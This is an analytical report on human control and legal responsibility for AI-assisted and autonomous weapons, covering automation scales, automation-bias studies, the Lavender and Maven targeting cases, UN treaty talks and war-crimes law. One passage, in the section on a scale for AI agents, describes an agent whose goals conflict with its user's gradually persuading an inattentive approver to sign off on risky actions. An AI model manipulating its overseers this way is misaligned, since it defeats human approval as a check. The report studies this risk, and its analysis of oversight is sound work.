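
Engineers have long graded how people and computers divide up a task. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles remotely. In the version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, the levels are roughly these:

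1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts and informs the person only if its program calls for it.
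10. It acts and ignores the person.

For weapons, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most. If the operator faints, gets distracted or cannot decide, a level 5 weapon holds fire, while a level 6 weapon attacks. This step is also roughly the line between a human in the loop and a human on the loop.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The brigade's drones with an approval button are highly automated when they search for vehicles and label them, at level 5 when someone must choose whether to attack, and highly automated again in the dive. The operator controls only the third stage and has to rely on what the first two produced.

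### A scale for AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
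| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only press an emergency off-switch |

("Operator" here means someone doing most of the work. The operator who presses "approve" for the drones would be an approver on this scale.)

They illustrate the scale with a single agent that researches the economic effects of generative AI. Its model, tools and task stay the same at every level, and only the user's role changes. At level 3, the agent might ask what kind of report the user wants. At level 4, it picks a format and asks the user to confirm. Autonomy is therefore a design choice that developers can make separately from capability.

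A Harpy does not fit even level 5 of the scale, because nobody can switch it off after launch. The scale also lets the "user" be another AI agent, so a company could describe its agent as needing approval when no human approves anything. This would be a serious problem if an army used the scale for targeting.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approver's role can become "meaningless rubber stamping". They also suggest that an agent whose objective conflicts with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. They conclude that an agent that needs a simple approval before it can earn money carries similar risks in practice to one that earns money by itself.

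Their proposed way of measuring an agent's level has a weakness here, because it measures how much help the agent needs, which is a matter of capability. Testers first run the agent alone, then add approvals, then advice and so on, until it succeeds often enough. The least help it needs to do so determines its level. A drone that can find tanks without help would come out at level 5 even if its developers had made it wait for approval before every attack.

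### What a single level hides

Two targeting programs can both be rated level 4 on the new scale and level 5 on the old one, even if one gives an officer twenty minutes, the original intelligence and a colleague to argue with, while the other gives only a name and an approval button. The level shows that someone must approve, but it doesn't cover any of the five checks.

An autonomy level also doesn't show who set the agenda. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) separates the authority to carry out a task from the authority to start it, to break it into parts and to change how people and AI work together. In targeting, an officer may approve every strike while software determines which people come up for approval, in what order and how many per hour. The officer can refuse a bad recommendation but cannot react to something the software left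 out, such as a report that a family has just moved into the building.

A low level of autonomy is not safe in itself either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) warns that people may rely too heavily on agents at level 1, where the user is supposedly in charge of everything.

### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, responded to advice on a military task, identifying whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either extensively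 tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. With an AI adviser, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for those who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew a little more, and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as evidence that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The differences are modest, though, and switching was not always a mistake, since some of the advice was right. People also switched more in the harder rounds, but those rounds were shorter and the aircraft in them were harder to see, so the experiment cannot show how much the shorter time mattered.

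In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the paper's statistical model gives estimates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

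That is encouraging, but it does not prove that training made the difference. The cadets volunteered, scored much higher than the civilians in the practice rounds (77% against 52%) and took the survey three years later. The model adjusts for practice scores but cannot adjust for every other difference between the groups. The survey also took a median of 12 minutes, so it is weak evidence of how people decide ten hours into a night shift.

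The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that distrust of algorithms was far more common than excessive trust. The 45% figure is probably misleading because it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right all along, and had no reason to switch, would then count as having rejected correct advice. The paper counts 516 trials, close to the roughly 519 expected if every easier round with AI advice was included (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, AI advice in 44% of rounds).

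Another result is relevant to what an army should tell its approvers. Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it described the adviser as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues treat this as well-calibrated trust, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The cadets responded sensibly to an assurance they could not check, so a false assurance would probably have misled them too.

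### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft, including a British Tornado. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents that killed three people. Failures in the system's automated tracking and in the equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles helped cause the accidents. In Horowitz and Kahn's account, a mistake by an automated decision aid set off a chain of human and machine errors, made worse by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

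That practice is a reason to look beyond the person at the console. Patriot has several modes with different degrees of autonomy, as Scharre notes, so people could choose how much to leave to the machine. If a unit routinely accepts the automated setting, a crew member who overrides it has to go against both the screen and the unit's habits, usually in a hurry. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that if soldiers are ordered to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote the orders. A test of the individual operator's bias would miss that fault.

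### The allegations about Lavender

Israel's Lavender program is the best-known case of alleged rubber-stamping. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war in Gaza. They said that in the war's first weeks Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely. One source reported normally spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. According to the investigation, the army knew the program was wrong in about 10% of cases.

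A single officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, compared with more than 12,000 hours at 20 minutes each. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and checking that they were male would have removed few of them.

The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement that The Guardian reprinted as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It said that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The table compares the two accounts against the five checks.

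| Check | Alleged in 2024 | Military's reply | Records that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | No figure | Times at which officers opened and approved each file |
| Information | No duty to examine the raw intelligence | Tools help analysts combine several sources | The screens and files that officers used |
| Ability to refuse | People often only a "rubber stamp" | Analysts must verify that targets are lawful | What happened after refusals |
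| Refusal rate | No figure | No figure | Refusals of correct and mistaken recommendations |
| Independent evidence | No thorough check required early in the war | Independent examination required | A sample of target files |

Much of the reply describes what the military's directives required, while the officers described what people did. Both could be accurate if officers skipped required checks. But the two accounts conflict over whether the army had given blanket approval to adopt Lavender's lists and whether an AI system identified militants at all. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024) focuses on whether analysts vetted targets after the system's initial screening, and thinks such tools could be useful if they did. RUSI cautions that outsiders cannot fully assess the claims without access to the systems.

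Kahn and colleagues doubt the claim that approvers spent only seconds on each target. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they write that it was "likely incorrect" and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, commanders made the crucial decision when they chose those levels, and that decision could still cause harm. According to Fortune (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. If so, whoever chose the cut-off helped determine how many innocent people were sent for approval, and even a diligent approver would have more misidentified people to catch after a commander lowered it.

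The dispute resumed in September 2026, when Abraham and Szor (2026) presented *‘NAZA’*, a film based on testimony from people involved in the bombing. Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* that the military again denied having let AI select targets. The military also argued that some of the witnesses were not fully qualified to testify, according to Shapiro (2026) in *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*. Neither the film nor the rebuttal has made public the records in the table's last column.

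### AI targeting in the war with Iran

There is less dispute that the United States used AI extensively in its 2026 war with Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. They had help from the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sensors and identifies possible targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that Maven gave senior commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days.

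A rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, does not show how long anyone had to decide on each. Twenty-five people working a ten-hour shift could spend 15 minutes on every target. Planners may also have chosen many of the first day's targets long before the war. Judging the approvals would require knowing how many people gave them, what they saw and how often they refused, and public accounts of the war do not include that information.

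Former officials quoted by O'Connor say that the systems largely performed as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Their informed opinion is consistent with rubber-stamping but does not establish that it happened. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the strike on a school in Minab, but the developer's view is not evidence that AI selected the school.

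### Whether decision support improves judgement

People can make terrible mistakes by rejecting a machine's output as well as by approving it. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favour of their own wrong judgement.

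In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, knowledge of AI seems to have helped people with little confidence in their own answers decide when to take AI advice. When switching answers made a difference, those who knew least about AI improved their answer only about half the time, about what blind switching would achieve. Those who knew most improved theirs nearly 70% of the time. However, people who know more about AI may also differ in other ways.

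Better tools could also free time for checking. Kahn and colleagues report that, before the Iran war, twenty people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than two thousand from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An army could use the freed staff time to examine each target more thoroughly or to attack more targets, and the staffing figures do not show which it will choose.

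In a statement to The Washington Post quoted by Ynet, the Israeli military says its tools have "minimized collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. The claim is plausible, but the tools' owner saying so is weak evidence. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, looked at early American use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm or improved accuracy. Civilian deaths rose, but Maven may not have been the cause, because more strikes or looser rules could have had the same effect.

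Greater accuracy would not necessarily mean fewer deaths either. If software cuts the share of mistaken strikes from 10% to 5%, but its speed lets an army carry out 400 strikes instead of 100, the number of mistaken strikes rises from 10 to 20. The commander who set that pace would have made the outcome worse, even if each approver was making better decisions than before.

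## Dividing duties among developers, commanders and operators before use

An approver who sees a tractor labelled "tank" is dealing with the results of earlier decisions and work by the people who chose the software's training images, tested it and decided to use it over farmland. The table lists the duties in the order the work is done. They are drawn from law, policy and good practice, so not every army imposes all of them.

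| Step | Who owes what to whom | Failure that could later count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The buying state tells the developer where and against what it will use the weapon; the developer tells the state what the weapon cannot do | A vague requirement, or silence about a known limit |
| Testing | Developers and government testers owe commanders error rates from realistic conditions | Testing only in easy conditions, or leaving out bad results |
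| Legal review | The state owes the other parties to its treaties a review of each new weapon | Fielding a weapon without a review, or changing it afterwards without a new one |
| Authorisation | The commander owes civilians limits on targets, area and time, and owes operators clear orders | Approving a search where mistakes were likely |
| Target verification | Those who plan or decide upon the attack owe civilians every feasible check | Skipping a check they could have made |
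| Supervision | Operators owe attention and a prompt stop; commanders owe them time, training and a stop control that works | Letting a mistaken attack continue, or giving one operator too much to watch |
| Record-keeping | Developers build the logs, and the armed forces preserve them for investigators | Missing or altered logs |

### Specification and testing

Armies settle many of these duties while buying a weapon. A SIPRI briefing that UNODA lists among the GGE's side events describes procurement as the phase in which states specify how people and machine will interact, conduct legal reviews and check that the system works. If the state asked for a drone that finds tanks in a desert and the brigade used it over farms, the developer could cite the specification in its defense. If the state asked for a drone that works over farmland and the developer trained the software on desert images,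 the specification would be evidence against the developer.

The GGE's draft report of July 2026 included requirements for testing in realistic and variable operational environments. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called such requirements essential to making human control meaningful. In a statement on an earlier draft, Stop Killer Robots urged caution about tests based on "realistic simulations". One reason for caution is that a simulation includes only the details its programmers thought to add, such as the mud, rust or hay bales on a tractor.

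The group dropped a paragraph that touched on developers' work more directly. Austria's delegate regretted losing it and said it had covered manufacturing, among other issues. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained on 3 September that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. He left the matter for possible future negotiations.

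### What a tester must report and a commander must ask

Suppose that the ten tanks in the story of the scattered formation have dispersed into an area with 1,000 vehicles, including the tanks. The drones' software detects 95% of tanks and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles. On average it will flag 9.5 of the 10 tanks and 9.9 of the 990 other vehicles. The share of detections that are wrong is therefore

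9.9 / (9.5 + 9.9) ≈ 51%

If the drones attacked every vehicle the software flagged as a tank, they would hit about as many other vehicles as tanks. Yet a tester could truthfully report that the software classifies 99% of the vehicles correctly. That figure is almost useless here, because a program that never flagged any vehicle as a tank would also be right 99% of the time.

The result depends heavily on how many of the vehicles are tanks. The table keeps the software the same and changes only the surroundings.

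| Where the drones look | Tanks flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of detections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A road with 10 tanks and 10 other vehicles | 9.5 | 0.1 | 1% |
| An area with 100 tanks and 900 other vehicles | 95 | 9 | 9% |
| An area with 10 tanks and 990 other vehicles | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
| An area with 1 tank and 999 other vehicles | 0.95 | 9.99 | 91% |

The brigade's drones could thus be quite accurate while the formation is on the road and wrong half the time twenty minutes later, even if the software develops no fault.

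The tester must report both error rates separately, because a single accuracy score hides the false alarm rate, and false alarms endanger civilians. The tester must also report the number of vehicles tested. One false alarm among 100 vehicles suggests a rate of 1%, but if the true rate were 3%, about a fifth of such tests would still produce one false alarm or none. At 3%, the software would flag 29.7 other vehicles in the brigade's area, and 76% of its detections would be wrong.

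An average can also hide which vehicles are at risk. If the area has 50 tractors and they cause all the false alarms, the software flags about one tractor in five. The tester should break down the errors by type of vehicle, and by weather, distance and camouflage where those matter.

Testers can't know how many tractors will be in a given valley on a given morning, so the commander has to ask the brigade's intelligence staff for that number and an estimate of how many tanks are still there. The commander should then ask what happens after a detection. An independent check that caught nine false alarms in ten, and never rejected a real tank, would leave about one wrong target among ten or eleven. A second look at the same blurred image might catch far fewer false alarms.

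This division of knowledge helps show who failed if a drone destroys a farm vehicle. A tester who knew about the tractors and left them out of the report withheld information the commander needed. If the report included the figure and the commander never asked how many farms were in the search area, the commander is mostly responsible for the failure.

### Legal review of the weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty belongs to the state, although its lawyers do the work. To do it well, they need the weapon's test results. Without them, they would have to guess whether a drone, for example, can distinguish tanks from tractors.

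The treaty binds only its parties, which do not include the United States or Türkiye. The Pentagon's directive separately requires legal reviews. Türkiye's delegate said that each state would conduct the reviews described in the GGE report in line with its own obligations, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September.

A favourable review should reassure the commander about the weapon in general, but using it in a particular attack can still be unlawful. The brigade's drones might be acceptable against a column on an empty road but not in a valley full of farms. A useful review would record the assumed conditions of use, so that the commander could tell when they no longer held.

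Software updates can quickly change a system's error rates. In the GGE's final week, one delegation particularly valued the draft's provision for reviewing substantive modifications to existing systems, according to a United Nations transcript. A developer who retrains the software therefore needs to tell the state what has changed, so that the lawyers know to review it.

### The GGE's rules on control and judgement

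The commander's authorisation is usually the last point at which one person can set the targets, the area and the duration together. The GGE spent much of its final week on how to describe that person's role. The week after the group adopted its report, the chair summarised it at a preparatory meeting. According to a UN transcript of the chair's remarks, the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. It also includes measures to reduce risks over a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Other measures cover responsibility and accountability.

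Earlier drafts had "human judgement and control", and the change of order was deliberate. According to the United Nations transcript of the debate, Israel's delegate argued that the old phrase encouraged people to read it as ongoing human control over the weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that the United States had gone further in March, rejecting the term "human control" and proposing "good faith human judgement and care" instead. US representatives argued that existing law does not require the fixed formulas other states wanted, and that these could needlessly restrict legitimate weapons.

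The ICRC's delegate said the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. A commander who sends a Harpy only where every radar is military exercises much of that control before launch.

Ireland proposed that people should also remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate replied that this seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy, and that nobody could intervene meaningfully when an air-defence system has only seconds to respond. The objection is strong for missiles approaching a ship but weaker for the brigade, whose drones spent twenty minutes in the air before the tanks scattered.

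Delegations also disagreed about whether the listed measures, such as limiting targets, area and duration, were compulsory. The ICRC called them a minimum that states must always apply, though the details would vary. Canada held that they depended on context and were not cumulative obligations. Türkiye later recorded its understanding that the references to control and judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. A prosecutor could therefore use the report to show what careful commanders do, but would need a legal rule from elsewhere to show that a commander had acted unlawfully.

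The drafts had one firm principle on accountability, which was that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed this statement, which was in the text that states debated in March. Delegations also supported placing these weapons under a responsible human chain of command. These provisions rule out holding the drone responsible, but they do not specify which person in the chain should answer for the farm vehicle.

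### What the group deleted on the last day

American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the report on 4 September, according to Prokerala's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Washington Post. The newspaper relied on documents and on three people familiar with the closed talks. It reported that the two delegations removed:

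- language requiring weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner
- a provision on ethical considerations
- a requirement that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack.

Neither government commented. Austria's public complaint about important deletions and last-minute changes by "a few delegations" fits the account, though it named nobody.

The July draft required the weapon's functions to be adequately predictable and reliable, and also covered traceability and explainability. The ICRC thought these requirements put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. The chair's later summary names none of the four qualities. It does mention the ability to understand a weapon's effects, but that is not a substitute for reliability, since the brigade's commander could understand that half the detections would be wrong.

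Without the words, it is harder to hold a developer or a buying state to a technical standard before anyone dies. Their absence does not make such an attack lawful, because the older duties to distinguish civilians from military targets and to take precautions still apply.

The deleted rule on human review is more puzzling. If it meant that someone must check each target, it would have been hard to reconcile with a weapon that by definition selects targets without human intervention, but if it meant only that someone must approve the type of target in advance, it would have added little to what commanders already do. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the final text does not reflect all the progress states had made but is still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

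### Verifying a target that nobody has picked yet

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, anyone who plans or decides on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are military objectives. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides this duty into four parts. The attacker must gather information about a possible target, assess how reliable that information is, classify the target under the law, and confirm that the target about to be hit is the one classified. Sari calls the last part individuation.

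The duty concerns a particular object, not a class of objects. Even after people establish that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, they must still determine whether the shape in front of a sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van, an example from the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). If people select the target, they can complete all four parts before launch. If the weapon selects it, people can classify tanks as lawful targets and set how close a match must be, but nobody can confirm the identity of a vehicle the weapon has not yet found. Sari concludes that the duty cannot end when someone activates the weapon.

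With the Harpy, people decide that hostile radars are military objectives, assemble the library of radar signals and set the confidence a match requires. The weapon then collects signals, assesses the match and picks out the radar. Rafael's SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, leaves more of this work to the machine. It learns what types of target look like and uses those visual features as a stand-in for the legally relevant ones. A tractor with a long pipe on its roof could share some of a tank's visual features without having any of the features that matter in law.

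The ICRC, by contrast, holds that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful. Before the weapon is activated, they must therefore be satisfied that every strike it could carry out, anywhere in the area and at any time during its operation, would be lawful.

Sari objects that if only a person may make each legal determination, as the ICRC holds, and nobody can identify the particular target until after activation, then no autonomous weapon could ever be used lawfully. The ICRC does not accept that conclusion, since it wants to ban some of these weapons and only restrict the others. It could answer that in some places, such as a stretch of open sea with nothing on it but enemy warships, a commander can be confident in advance about anything the weapon might hit. That answer works in a few settings, but elsewhere Sari seems right that some of the verification takes place inside the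 weapon, whatever one thinks the law should allow.

Both views lead the brigade to the same decision. The software fails the ICRC's test because the commander knows that 990 other vehicles are in the area and that the software will flag about ten of them. Sari's test allows a machine to do a verification task only if the operator can anticipate how it will perform and account for its performance afterwards. The software fails this test too, because the operator can anticipate that it will perform badly.

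Sari describes three ways to carry out the duties that remain after activation. The weapon can hand control back to a person, make the assessment itself, or break off any attack that would require an assessment it cannot make. Current systems cannot assess whether expected civilian harm would be excessive, so the second option is unavailable for that question. The third would make the drones hold fire over most of the farmland, since even expected damage to a barn requires that assessment.

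Sari calls the first option operationally self-defeating because it slows an attack so much. That seems too pessimistic in the brigade's case. Nineteen detections at five minutes each would take one operator 95 minutes, or four operators about 25. Some tanks might escape in that time, but the law requires what is feasible, and it would be hard to argue that this was infeasible. If the brigade had a working radio link and spare operators, its failure to use them could count against whoever planned the attack.

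### Supervision and records in the Senate's draft defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026, and the draft turns several of these duties into features that a weapon must have. According to the Arms Control Association, it keeps the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. To make that possible, weapons would have to:

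- allow operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end an attack
- include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

If the committee means these requirements literally, an American version of the Harpy would not qualify, because nobody can monitor or recall it after launch. The draft is stricter here than the directive, which would allow such a weapon after senior review. The committee otherwise supports autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

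An investigator of the farm driver's death would need the required records to establish which software version the drone was running, what its camera recorded, how strongly the image matched a tank and when the radio link failed. Only the developer can build a system that saves all this, and making sure the data survives is up to the brigade. A drone that destroys itself in an attack also destroys any onboard log, so it would have to transmit the log first or leave a copy behind.

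The draft would also set up a central repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If another brigade's drones had already dived at a tractor and missed, this brigade could have learned of it from the repository. The repository would also make it harder for a developer or commander to claim later that they had not known of a problem.

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to test the weapons and ensure that they work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt. But the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Congress can assign the duty by law, but the office would still need people to run the tests, such as driving tractors past the drones.

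Much of the committee's text comes from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft. The text would write the directive's senior review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish the review by rewriting its own policy. The provisions had not become law by 3 December, when The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were still weighing what else to put in the defence bill.

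### Tracking, tracing and the difficulty of checking them

Assigning every step in the table to a competent person could still leave nobody in real control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The brigade's commander had reasons to destroy tanks and to spare farmers, so the attack on the farm vehicle was a failure of tracking. A drone that tracked those reasons would dive at a tank but turn away from a tractor, or from a tank whose crew had climbed out to surrender.

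Tracing further requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to meet two conditions. This person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. In the brigade's case, perhaps an engineer knew about the tractors but never expected to answer for an attack, while the commander expected to answer for it but had never heard about the tractors. Each would then have met only one of the conditions.

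Neither condition requires a human in the loop. A torpedo that homes in on the only ship for miles may satisfy both even after its crew has lost contact with it, while an operator who approves targets every few seconds without understanding them may satisfy neither. This is an advantage of the account over terms such as "in the loop".

The main difficulty is verifying that a system meets the conditions. Tracking concerns what a weapon would do in circumstances that have not arisen, and testers can try only some of these circumstances. Even 300 trials without a mistake are compatible with a failure rate of about 1%. Moral reasons are even harder to test, because engineers must replace "spare people who are surrendering" with something a camera can detect, such as raised hands. Tracing depends partly on what somebody understood, which a signature on a training form does not prove. Sari similarly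 complains that abstractions such as meaningful human control do little to clarify what compliance requires in concrete cases.

The complaint is fair if someone offers the two conditions as a rule for inspectors, but they are more useful for choosing what to inspect. An army could test commanders on the error rates of the weapons they authorise. It could also name one officer for each system who has seen the test results and accepts responsibility in writing for its use. Neither measure would prove that tracing holds, but either could have revealed the gap between the engineer and the commander before the launch.

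### Whether a developer may limit use

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about whether a developer may forbid certain uses of its model or only warn customers against them. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that nobody would use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). When negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

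Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that the best current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A developer ought to disclose such limits at the specification stage, and the detector calculation shows why. A company that has never measured how often its model mistakes a tractor for a tank cannot give a commander the figures needed to authorise an attack. It might reasonably decline to supply the model for that purpose, especially since it may never learn how the military uses it.

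The Pentagon also has reasons to insist on all lawful uses. Laws and the directive already govern autonomous weapons, and the officials who apply them answer to an elected government, unlike a company's executives. A supplier knows little about a particular battle. Armed forces that had built Claude into their systems might not want to discover during a war that the company interpreted "fully autonomous" more broadly than they did.

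Courts have split over two Pentagon designations. *Anthropic Beat the Pentagon in Court* (Isenberg, 2026) reports that on 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled one unlawful, calling it "arbitrary and capricious" and retaliation that violated the First Amendment. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to conclude that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk covered by law. This ruling did not overturn the first, because the Pentagon had relied on separate legal powers for the two designations. Anthropic disagreed with the appeals court's ruling and said it was considering further review.

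Both cases concerned only how the government may respond to a developer's limits, not whether a developer may set them. Anthropic remained free to refuse, but under the September ruling a company that refuses can lose its military customers, including contractors who would have accepted its terms. A developer's limits also bind only that developer, and the Pentagon can look for another supplier that sets fewer.

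Even if the Pentagon accepted a ban on fully autonomous weapons, the ban would probably not stop an army from using Claude to recommend targets to an officer who approves each one in twenty seconds. The developer would still have a duty to tell that officer the model's error rates. If the developer had warned in writing that the model was unfit to pick targets, the warning would count heavily against whoever authorised using it for that purpose. A developer that sold the same model for every lawful purpose without testing it for targeting would find it harder to blame the customer.

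## Assigning criminal responsibility after an unlawful attack

An unlawful attack is not necessarily a crime. Planners who skip a feasible check breach their duty to take precautions, and their state may be responsible for the breach. But international law does not make that breach a crime in itself, as Spadaro points out in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023). A criminal case can therefore depend on what the commander knew. If a developer warned in writing that its software mistakes tractors for tanks, a prosecutor could use the warning as evidence of that knowledge.

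To convict anyone of a war crime over the farm driver's death, a prosecutor would have to prove both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. The drone cannot be the defendant, because the International Criminal Court (ICC), which the Rome Statute of 1998 created, tries only natural persons.

### The operator's act and state of mind

The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. The brigade's operators launched the drones at tanks, and one drone attacked a farmer. Bo (2025) reports in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that the legal scholar Paola Gaeta has questioned whether an attack caused by a software failure is the user's act at all. That doubt carries less weight here because the software made the kind of mistake that its error rate predicts.

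The operators' state of mind is harder to establish. Article 30 of the Statute normally requires "intent and knowledge". People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". According to Spadaro, the ICC's appeals judges have interpreted the latter to mean that the consequence must be virtually certain. An operator who believes that the drones will hit only tanks does not meet the standard, even if the belief is careless. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses a person if it negates the required state of mind.

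Additional Protocol I instead prohibits "wilfully" making civilians the object of attack. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) interpreted the word in its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded the forces around Sarajevo during a campaign of sniping and shelling. The judges held that a person who attacks civilians recklessly acts wilfully, but that negligence is not enough. Case Matrix Network, an online legal resource, quotes a later appeals ruling to the same effect.

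A reckless person knowingly takes a serious and unjustified risk, while a negligent person misses a risk they should have noticed. The tribunal has closed, but a national court trying someone for a serious breach of the Protocol could follow its interpretation. An operator who launched the drones after reading the developer's warning might therefore be guilty in one court and not in another.

The tribunal also required proof that the attacker knew the victims were civilians. In cases of doubt, the prosecution had to show that no reasonable person could have believed the target was a combatant. This rule suits a sniper, who can see the person being targeted. In the brigade's case, perhaps nobody looked at the farm vehicle before the drone hit it, so a court would first have to decide whether knowing that there were civilians in the area was enough to meet the knowledge requirement.

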